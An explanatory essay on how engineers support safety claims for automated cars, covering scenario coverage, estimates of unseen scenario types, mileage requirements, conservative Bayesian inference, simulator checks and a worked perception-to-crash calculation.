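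It's unclear whether this pattern holds for a learned detector. In NIST's example, a program fails when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, and both conditions have names, whereas a detector may fail because of a pixel pattern that nobody has named. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that developers cannot anticipate every rare case, especially at the level of pixels.

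The abstract of *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the share of untested combinations to help estimate the remaining risk. That share is a useful warning but not a probability of failure, because an untested 1% of combinations might never occur on real roads or might occur on every winter commute.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the frequencies of scenario types in recorded driving to decide when to stop searching for new types. It treats the search as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to complete an album. The length of the search depends largely on how rare the rarest scenario type is.

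One study sorts recorded scenes into types and assumes that the recordings have missed one more type, with frequency p. It then simulates how many scenes are needed to see every type. When the missing type is much rarer than the others, the number of types already known hardly matters, and the result is close to what you get by considering the missing type alone. The chance of not seeing that type in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. A 99% chance of seeing it therefore requires about 4,600 scenes if it makes up one scene in 1,000, and about 46,000 if it makes up one in 10,000.

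In one example, 50,000 scenes contained 45 scenario types. Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with 99% probability, no unseen type has a frequency of one in 10,000 or more. This slightly overstates the result, which is that such a type, if it existed, would have had a 99% chance of appearing. The probability that it exists also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Three of the four sets of frequencies in the study are fictional, so its numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about traffic.

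A more serious limitation is that the method assumes only one type is missing. There may be thousands, each extremely rare but together quite common. If many rare types exist, some will appear exactly once in the recordings, which gives some indication of the missing types' combined frequency.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next scene belongs to an unseen type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of scenes. If 12 types of condition each appeared exactly once in 10,000 scenes, the estimated chance is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The reasoning is that if one scene were removed at random, there would be a 12 in 10,000 chance that its type didn't appear among the other 9,999. The estimate is rough because the count is so small, and another sample could easily have produced 8 or 16.

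At a chance of 0.12% per scene, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 100 scenes a day will meet about 120 scenes a day of types missing from the original sample. Most may be harmless, but if the cars handled 1% of them badly, the fleet would still have more than one hazardous scene a day.

Both methods assume that the scenes are independent draws from the conditions the fleet will meet. Recordings often violate this assumption. If a car follows a lorry carrying a boat for five consecutive scenes, "boat on a lorry" counts as a type seen five times, and the Good-Turing estimate is too low. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Conditions also change over time. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, that every software update and every change in the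 car's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

The estimate also depends on how types are defined. Someone who labels kangaroos, deer and escaped horses as "animal" will find fewer types that appear only once than someone who labels them separately, and so will get a lower estimate for the same roads.

### A different surprise each time

Finding and fixing a problem should make a car safer, but perhaps very slowly. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that driving until something fails and then fixing it may never achieve acceptable safety if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that rare ones together make up a substantial share of the total.

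Two hypothetical cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every 5,000 km. The first car's surprises come from 20 types, each of which occurs once every 100,000 km. A million kilometres of testing would almost certainly reveal all 20, and fixing them would remove the danger. The second car's surprises come from 50,000 types, each of which occurs once every 250 million km. The same amount of testing would reveal about 200 types, and fixing them would remove 0.4% of the danger, leaving one surprise every 5,020 km. Halving the second car's original rate of surprises would take about 173 million km of testing.

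The two cars would look equally dangerous at the start of testing, but developers could tell them apart by tracking what share of the types of surprise have been seen only once. If that share falls quickly as they collect more data, they may be able to fix most of the problems one at a time, but they can't if it barely falls.

The calculation for the second car assumes that each fix works for only one type, which is too pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, is an edge case. A developer who encountered this case could add many kinds of clothing and reflection to the training data, and might fix hundreds of types at once. Koopman's 2018 post also recommends generalising from observed surprises to whole classes of them. It isn't settled how heavy the tail is on real roads,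 and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* describes it only as potentially heavy.

Koopman recommends more broadly that a car be able to notice when it faces something unfamiliar and stay safe anyway, and the later essay argues for remote human assistance. A car that does this reliably needs fewer fixes. But developers would have to test whether it notices unfamiliar things, and they again have no complete list of them to test it on.

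### Scenarios or miles

Coverage treats all the situations in the set as equally important unless someone weights them. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operating profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. If logical scenario i makes up a share wᵢ of driving, and the car fails in a fraction fᵢ of its concrete scenarios, the overall probability is the sum of wᵢ × fᵢ. Here is an example with invented numbers for a motorway:

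| Logical scenario | Share of driving | Failures within it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle in lane | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 per million |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 per million |
| A pedestrian is on the road | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 per million |

The total is about 12 failures per million scenarios, and most of them involve pedestrians. A test set that includes all three rows has 100% coverage, whatever the other columns contain. If pedestrians were present in 0.2% of scenarios, the risk would nearly double even though the car and the test coverage stayed the same.

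Zhao and colleagues then compare two ways of testing. In mileage-based testing, scenarios occur as often as they do in normal driving. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the scenarios, usually because they look difficult. To compare them, the researchers adapt a model from software engineering in which a car has one fault, the fault causes failure in a fraction q of normal scenarios, and developers fix it completely as soon as a test reveals it. After t mileage-based tests, the expected probability of failure is q(1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, each test of logical scenario i reveals the fault with probability dᵢ. After tᵢ tests of each of n logical scenarios, the expected probability is

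q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

If the fault is equally easy to find in every logical scenario, scenario-based testing is better exactly when each chosen test is more likely to reveal it than a random one. The result is less obvious when the fault occurs in only one logical scenario and engineers divide their tests equally. Scenario-based testing is then better if that scenario is much rarer on the road than 1/n, and mileage-based testing is better if it is much more common. With 10,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios, the model gives these results for two invented faults:

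| | Fault in a rare scenario | Fault in a common scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario's share of driving | 0.1% | 20% |
| Failures within the scenario | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the fault survives mileage-based testing | 82% | 14% |
| Chance that the fault survives scenario-based testing | 13% | 90% |

The fault in the common scenario causes ten times as many failures in use, and scenario-based testing would probably miss it. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

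The assumption of a perfect fix is doubtful for learned components, since retraining can make a detector worse in conditions it used to handle. Engineers also don't have to divide their tests equally. But the model does show that difficult scenarios are not always the better use of a test budget. It makes sense to use difficult scenarios to look for faults and random samples of normal driving to estimate the remaining risk. Difficult scenarios can contribute to that estimate if testers know how often each would occur and adjust for it. If they make pedestrians 100 times more common than on the road, they should give each failure involving a pedestrian a hundredth of the weight.

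### When a simulator can stand in for the road

Engineers run many of these tests in simulation, which is cheap and endangers nobody. The results are evidence about the real car only if the simulator resembles the road in the ways that matter. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* explains that sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate, so real-world tests of perception remain essential. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that the driving models used to simulate traffic often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates even after calibration on real data, largely because they represent rare behaviour poorly.

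Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check on the simulator. Developers run some scenarios on the road and comparable ones in the simulator, then compare the failure rates. The simulator passes if they can be confident enough that the rates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In the paper's invented example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. The road tests produce 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, a rate of 3.4%.

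| Simulator | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, with more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

More runs reduce the random error in the simulated rate but can't remove bias in the simulator, so developers may have to improve the simulator. Once the improved version passes, they run 50,000 scenarios and get 1,415 near misses. The 95% confidence interval for the simulated near-miss rate is 2.69% to 2.98%.

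This is the rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%. The simulated runs can narrow that range only if developers have other reasons to trust the simulator, such as good evidence for its physical models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the method for combining the two kinds of evidence to future work.

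Crashes are harder to check than near misses. A sample of 500 road scenarios would probably contain no crashes, so a simulator in which cars never crash would match its crash rate. The real and simulated cars can also fail at similar rates but in different ways. For example, the real car might brake too late for cyclists and the simulated one for lorries. The check also gives equal weight to missing a real hazard and inventing one, although missing one is far worse.

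### Evidence for the list of factors

Coverage is measured against a chosen list of factors and values. The Good-Turing estimate also depends on such a list, because someone has to decide what counts as a new type. An assurance case that cites 95% coverage should therefore include a separate argument for the list.

Published classifications are a reasonable start. De Gelder and colleagues suggest taking tags from ISO 34504, which categorises test scenarios, when developers have defined the ODD according to ISO 34503. A shared list makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out an inconvenient factor, and a reviewer can ask about anything missing. Developers also need to justify shortening the list. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that covers combinations of two or three values, but only for factors considered influential,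 so the coverage score will not reveal the mistake if engineers wrongly dismiss the colour of the road surface.

Recordings from the places where the car will operate are stronger evidence, because they can reveal scenarios missing from the list. Developers can check whether their categories account for every moment and every nearby road user, as de Gelder and colleagues did, and whether new types of scenario are becoming rarer. The recordings need to represent the conditions the car will meet, which may differ from the written ODD. They also need to be complete, because if the sensors missed a cyclist, the categories could account for everything in the data and still leave the cyclist out.

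Failures are perhaps the most direct test of the list of factors. If a car handles one scene and fails in another that has the same value for every factor, the list must lack a factor or use values that are too broad, unless the car behaves randomly. The surprising lidar scenes that Adee and colleagues gave to their experts were evidence of this kind, and led them to add traffic density. A manufacturer could report how many of its recent failures the list explains and how many required extending it. If most of the failures required a new factor, high coverage of the old list would be weak evidence of safety.

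## How much safe driving does a safety claim need?

Scenario coverage measures which situations engineers have tried, but a carmaker also has to support a claim about how often the car will hurt someone. The most direct evidence comes from driving the car and counting its failures, including those nobody imagined. Collecting enough of this evidence takes a large number of miles.

### The rule of three

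Suppose a car has driven n miles without killing anyone, and every mile carries the same small probability p of a death, independently of every other mile. The chance of such a clean record is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, by the same formula as for an unseen type of scenario. This is about 5% when np = 3, so if p were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

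As with unseen scenarios, the probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability. A fair coin has a 3% chance of landing heads five times in a row, but someone who sees a coin from their own pocket do this should still think it is probably fair.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, developers need 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they require fewer miles:

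| What developers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if the test has no failures) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% (if it equals the human rate) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

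The figure in the second row is so much larger because precision depends on the number of deaths counted. An estimate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, and a safer car has to drive farther before that many occur.

The 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths during the test. A single death would replace the 3 in the formula with about 4.7 and raise the total to 435 million miles. The human benchmark has also changed over time. In 1994, the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. This would reduce the requirement to 64 million miles, but a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then have an even chance of passing.

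### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers met the same problem earlier, with stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

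Butler and Finelli, of NASA, also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

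Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on how independently the programs fail. In one design, three teams write separate programs, and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

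Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing the programs together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Systems that seldom have to act and are quick to test are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.3 years. A car's perception software processes many images a second, so it gains little from quick tests.

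Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in an article that also appeared in 1993. They found that testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice each supported only limited claims. Combining them supported stronger claims, but for some real systems these still fell several orders of magnitude short of the required dependability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they looked back at the article and considered its message still valid. They objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit, since what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the claims then depended on whether the simulation, and the software that checks its results, could be trusted.

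Standards have not resolved the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

### Starting from a partial belief

Before a car reaches public roads, engineers have analysed its triggering conditions, run simulations and checked its emergency systems. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results of driving.

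A complete prior must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. The invented detail hardly matters if the test produces many failures, but it can determine the conclusion if the test produces none.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design target, and does not have to invent a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the test. If that prior gives 95% confidence, every other prior that fits the belief gives at least 95%.

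Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a theorem of this kind for driverless cars. Let ε be the design target for deaths per mile, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p the less demanding rate that the carmaker wants to claim. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

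θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior here allows only two possibilities. With probability θ, the car only just meets its target, and with probability 1 − θ, its death rate is slightly above p. Of the cars that are too dangerous, one that is only slightly so is the hardest to detect, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test.

Suppose the design target is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the carmaker wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are. Zhao and colleagues give the results for priors of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the formula:

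| Prior confidence that the car meets its target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

With a 90% prior, the carmaker needs only 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the 3/n rule requires. But those miles only raise the assessor's confidence to 95% from the 90% held before testing. The formula also cannot support a claim stronger than the design target, however long the test.

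With the 90% prior, a death during testing would raise the total needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The theorem has a more general form for tests with failures, which includes a limit on how safe any car could be. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. After a death, the worst prior is one in which a good car would be almost as safe as the limit allows, since a death would then be extremely unlikely in a good car and so would be strong evidence that the car isn't good.

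So the argument depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They think a strong prior is most plausible when a simple safety system without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, backs up the learned software. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods.

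In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses claiming accidents to be sufficiently improbable are often wrong. Littlewood and Strigini had complained that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to see how an assessor could defend 90% rather than 70%, and at 70% the formula requires about 195 million miles.

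### When a log says only "failure"

Conservative inference keeps an assessor from inventing a prior, but the assessor can still leave out evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks each plan the driving software makes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous plan, and a log might record both just as "failure".

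They proved four theorems about the least confidence an assessor can have that the monitor's total failure rate is low enough. The theorems differ in whether the log records the type of failure, and in whether the assessor can set a minimum for each type's rate or only for the total rate. In the numerical example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions. If the monitor never fails, the assessor needs the same number of decisions under all four theorems to reach 95% confidence in a given bound.

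They diverge after a single failure. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To regain the lost confidence, it needs roughly this many further decisions without a failure:

| What the assessor can rule out beforehand | Log omits the type | Log records the type |
|---|---|---|
| A total failure rate below some minimum | 10 billion | No number is enough |
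| A rate below some minimum for either type | 10 billion | 10 trillion |

An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed ends up more confident in it than one who knows how it failed. Suppose the monitor allowed a dangerous plan. An assessor with a minimum only for the total failure rate can't rule out that a good monitor would never make this mistake and would err only by intervening needlessly. In the worst case, the failure therefore proves that the monitor isn't a good one, and no later success can change that. If the log records only "failure", the assessor can still attribute it to a needless intervention, which a good monitor might make.

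The exact gap should not be taken too seriously, because it depends on the minimum rate for each type, which Salako and Muhammad set at 10⁻¹⁵, a rate nobody could measure. Their remedy doesn't depend on that number. If the log omits the types, the assessor should repeat the calculation for every possible mix and use the lowest result. For two failures, for example, the possible mixes are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

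Recording the types from the start would be better, but when the monitor intervenes and nothing bad happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in simulation, to decide whether the intervention was necessary.

### Expanding the fleet in stages

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could drive the required 275 million miles in six weeks. She argued that widespread deployment would be the true test of safety. The obvious objection is that this evidence would be available only after the cars were released, too late to justify releasing them.

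Staged deployment is a partial answer. A company releases a small fleet and expands it only while its record stays good. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini published in 2022. Before each stage, the assessor uses conservative inference to find the lowest defensible probability that the fleet will get through a limited future period without a failure.

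A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault that could ever kill anyone, and has no opinion about how dangerous it is otherwise. Before the car has driven at all, the assessor can promise only a 90% chance of getting through the first stage without a death. After some driving without a death, the worst prior gives these results:

| Length of the next stage, compared with all driving so far | Lowest chance of no deaths in it |
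|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.6% |
| The same | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |

In the middle row, the worst case is a faulty car that kills someone about once per 1.4 times the distance driven so far. A fault that rare could have gone unnoticed until now and still appear soon. The percentages are the same after a thousand miles as after a hundred million, so a company can keep doubling its mileage without the risk rising from one stage to the next.

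Staging limits how many people a bad car endangers before the first death reveals the problem, provided that the company then stops, but it doesn't make the car any safer. It also doesn't justify the first stage, which has to rest on the prior, perhaps with a human driver ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, along with regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini mention setting a less strict requirement at the start of a system's life. They point out that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can inform but not settle.

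### Six weeks in summer

These calculations assume that the car will meet the same conditions in future, that its miles are independent trials, and that the car doesn't change. Statistical confidence doesn't reflect doubts about these assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that an assurance case state the statistical confidence and separately list possible mistakes in the assumptions as defeaters.

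Ten thousand cars might drive 275 million miles in six weeks, but a six-week test in summer would include no icy roads. The 3/n bound applies only to the operating profile of the test (the mix of conditions the cars drove in), and the human benchmark has to match that profile. Cars that drive only on easy roads in good weather should do better than the average human driver, whose record includes driving in blizzards. An attacker who chooses the inputs can deliberately change the profile by making a rare and dangerous condition common.

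The assumption of independence fails for a related reason. Cars in the same city share the same weather, so a mild winter may produce millions of clean miles that amount to a single observation about winters. Salako and Muhammad found that when an assessor suspects each result may depend on the one before, worst-case confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, but then falls towards zero. We would expect a very long run of successes from a good monitor, but also from a bad one in persistently easy conditions. Driving in other places and seasons might distinguish between them, but more of the same driving can't.

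Software updates are perhaps the most serious problem, because they happen so often. Suppose a company releases new software every month and treats each version as a new car. A fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles between releases, so a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 150 times the human one. With 10,000 cars, the bound is still 1.5 times the human rate. After a death, the company will probably redesign something, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign could make the data about deaths obsolete.

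Discarding all earlier evidence after each update seems too strict, since most updates presumably improve the car. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues includes a second theorem for this case. The assessor now also states a confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the prior for it was 90%, the new version needs this many miles to support the same claim:

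| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor has no direct reason to believe that it meets the design target. A longer record for the old version does not always help, because in the worst case an extremely good record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect and that the update made it less safe. The same theorem applies when an unchanged car is moved to a new city.

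Zhao and colleagues consider disengagements, when a human driver takes over during testing, useful for planning tests but misleading as evidence of safety. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so trends appear sooner, and companies might cite a falling rate to show that updates help. But drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and they can miss real dangers, especially once a car is good enough for them to relax. A falling rate also doesn't show that the latest version, which is the one on the road, is an improvement on the previous one.

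Safe driving by earlier versions would be stronger evidence about a new one if the car had a simple safety system that stayed the same when the learned software changed. If that system prevented nearly all serious accidents, the car's overall death rate might stay roughly constant from one version to the next. But retraining the driving software changes the mistakes that the safety system has to catch. A system that reliably stops the car when a sensor fails would be of little use if the new version's typical mistake was to drive through a crossing it had failed to recognise.

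## How does a perception error rate become a claim about crashes?

Road testing measures a crash rate directly, but it takes millions of miles, and every software update casts doubt on the result. Engineers can measure a detector's miss rate much faster by running it on labelled images. If they could calculate a crash rate from the miss rate, they could judge a retrained detector without repeating all the driving. Published safety cases tend to omit this calculation. A template by Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, includes the sample claims that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that the template does not show how the detector's performance affects the number of crashes.

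The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a proposed template for this part of the argument. It uses GSN, but arithmetic connects each claim to the claims beneath it. Generalising from test results, which requires most of the judgement, happens only at the bottom of the tree.

### From frames to crashes

The top claim in ISCaP is that the probability of a crash caused by a perception error, in any one frame, is below some limit. A frame is a single reading from a sensor, such as one camera image. Engineers divide this probability among hazardous situations, such as approaching a stopped car or turning left across traffic. For each situation, they multiply three numbers:

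crash probability = exposure × chance of a harmful sequence of errors × chance of a crash after that sequence

The middle term concerns a sequence of errors because a single missed frame rarely matters. Engineers also have to show that no other sequence of errors could cause a crash in that situation. They then add up the results for all the listed situations, plus a residual for situations that nobody listed. The total must stay within the limit, so if left turns contribute too much, engineers can improve the detector for left turns or reduce the contribution from other situations.

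A detector's error rate depends on conditions such as rain, light and the colour of other cars. ISCaP therefore divides each situation into groups of conditions, which engineers can take from a checklist such as CV-HAZOP. They measure the error rate in each group and weight it by how common those conditions are, using sources such as weather records and vehicle sales. They count only errors that could contribute to the crash being assessed. If that crash is hitting a stopped car ahead, for example, they count failures to detect that car but not failures to detect one in a side street.

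Czarnecki and Kuwajima, who both worked on ISCaP, argue that this approach can support a safety claim without identifying triggering conditions. Engineers can measure how often a detector misses cars in the rain even if nobody can explain why it missed a particular car. Retraining also becomes easier to handle, because the situations, their exposure and the test images stay the same, so engineers only have to measure the error rates again and recalculate.

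### The other 0.6%

The residual is the hardest term to estimate, because it covers situations that are not on the list. Salay and colleagues suggest using a typology of pre-crash situations from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. If a safety case deals with every situation in the typology where a perception error could cause a crash, the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for estimating the residual.

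This rests on two stated assumptions, that data about crashes caused by humans also apply to automated cars and that only reported crashes of light vehicles matter. The first is doubtful, because the 0.6% is a share of the crashes that people have, so it reflects what people find difficult. If an automated car crashed 100 times as often as people do in the unlisted situations, those situations alone would give it 60% as many crashes as human drivers have in total. The typology cannot rule this out, because it contains no information about how automated cars behave.

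A typology of situations can also cover a crash without covering its cause. If a detector mistakes a stationary lorry for a bridge and the car hits the lorry, the result is an ordinary rear-end collision, which the typology includes even if nobody working on the car had thought of that mistake.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one situation. A car is driving at 40 km/h through a small German city in clear summer daylight, and its lidar-based detector has to pick out a stopped car ahead. The moving car starts to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped one and takes 5.5 seconds to stop. The lidar records ten frames a second, so it records 55 while the car is stopping.

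If the software registers the road as clear, the car stops braking and may accelerate. In the worst case, five frames (0.48 seconds) of this, starting about 20 metres from the stopped car, are enough to cause a collision. But the detector passes its results to a tracker, which drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

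The researchers measured the miss rate on KITTI, a public set of recordings from around Karlsruhe. They separated out crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
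| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The upper bounds on the miss rate allow for sampling error at 99% confidence. For a measured rate m in N frames, the bound is m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N). With only 67 crowded frames, the bound is more than twice the measured rate.

The next row treats each frame as an independent trial. If the miss rate is p, the chance of exactly k misses in 55 frames is C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose the k missed frames. Summing this from k = 14 to k = 55 gives the figures in the table. The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, so a harmful sequence occurs in at most about one approach in 10,000.

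For exposure, the researchers assume that the car meets a stopped car at every junction, and that junctions are 500 metres apart. The car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so exposure is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022. They also assume that every sequence with at least 14 misses ends in a crash, which makes the last factor 1. The result is

0.0022 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame

At ten frames a second, this is about one crash every 126 hours, or every 5,000 km. Based on the figures in Kalra and Paddock's report, American drivers have a reported crash about once every 850,000 km.

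The car would probably crash much less often than this, because the figure is an upper bound and almost every step in the calculation is conservative. Many junctions have no stopped car, and the car often drives below its top speed. Fourteen misses scattered through the approach do no harm, because the tracker fills in any gap shorter than nine frames, but the calculation counts them as a crash. However, the situation covers only one way of crashing, so a full safety case would add others, along with the residual, which the example leaves blank.

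Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving but contribute 89% of the total because so few of them were tested. The detector missed about three of the 67 cars in these scenes, a slightly lower rate than in normal scenes. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same miss rate, the bound would have fallen to about one crash per 1,100 hours with no change to the detector. A developer who wanted to improve this safety case should start by collecting more crowded scenes.

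### Misses that come together

The assumption that misses are independent errs in the other direction. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector fails to recognise a strangely shaped trailer in one frame, it will probably fail again a tenth of a second later, because the trailer will look almost the same.

In the extreme case, the detector either sees a stopped car in every frame or misses it in every frame. The chance of a harmful sequence is then simply the miss rate. With the same upper bounds, this is 0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070, about 700 times the published figure. The formula gives these results for different assumptions:

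| Assumption | One crash per |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, measured miss rates in place of upper bounds | 21,500 hours |
| Independent misses, upper bounds (the published calculation) | 126 hours |
| The same, except that the detector never sees one stopped car in 1,000 | 11 hours |
| Perfectly correlated misses, upper bounds | 11 minutes |

Assuming perfect correlation is too pessimistic. A lidar picks up more detail as it gets closer to a car, so the detector should recognise most cars eventually, and testing would quickly reveal a system that crashed every 11 minutes. Having one car in 1,000 be invisible to the detector is more worrying because it is plausible and hard to notice. It would raise the overall miss rate from 5.2% to about 5.3%, well within the sampling error, but make the bound 11 times worse. An attacker who could choose which car stood at the junction would choose an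 invisible one.

A test set of separate frames cannot reveal this problem, however large it is. Engineers need recordings of whole approaches to many different cars to count how often the detector repeatedly misses the same car. Grouping the data by condition helps only if someone thinks to give the trailer its own group. Even if Czarnecki and Kuwajima are right that engineers don't need to know why a detector fails, they still need to know whether its failures have a common cause.

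Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested a related model of braking against a real driving system in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that the car could miss a stopped vehicle in up to 16 frames without a collision. They made the detector miss the vehicle for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the worst moment of the approach, and simulated each length 100 times. None of the simulations with 23 misses ended in a collision, but 17% of those with 24 and all of those with 27 did. The predicted limit was lower than the simulated one mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost sight of the vehicle.

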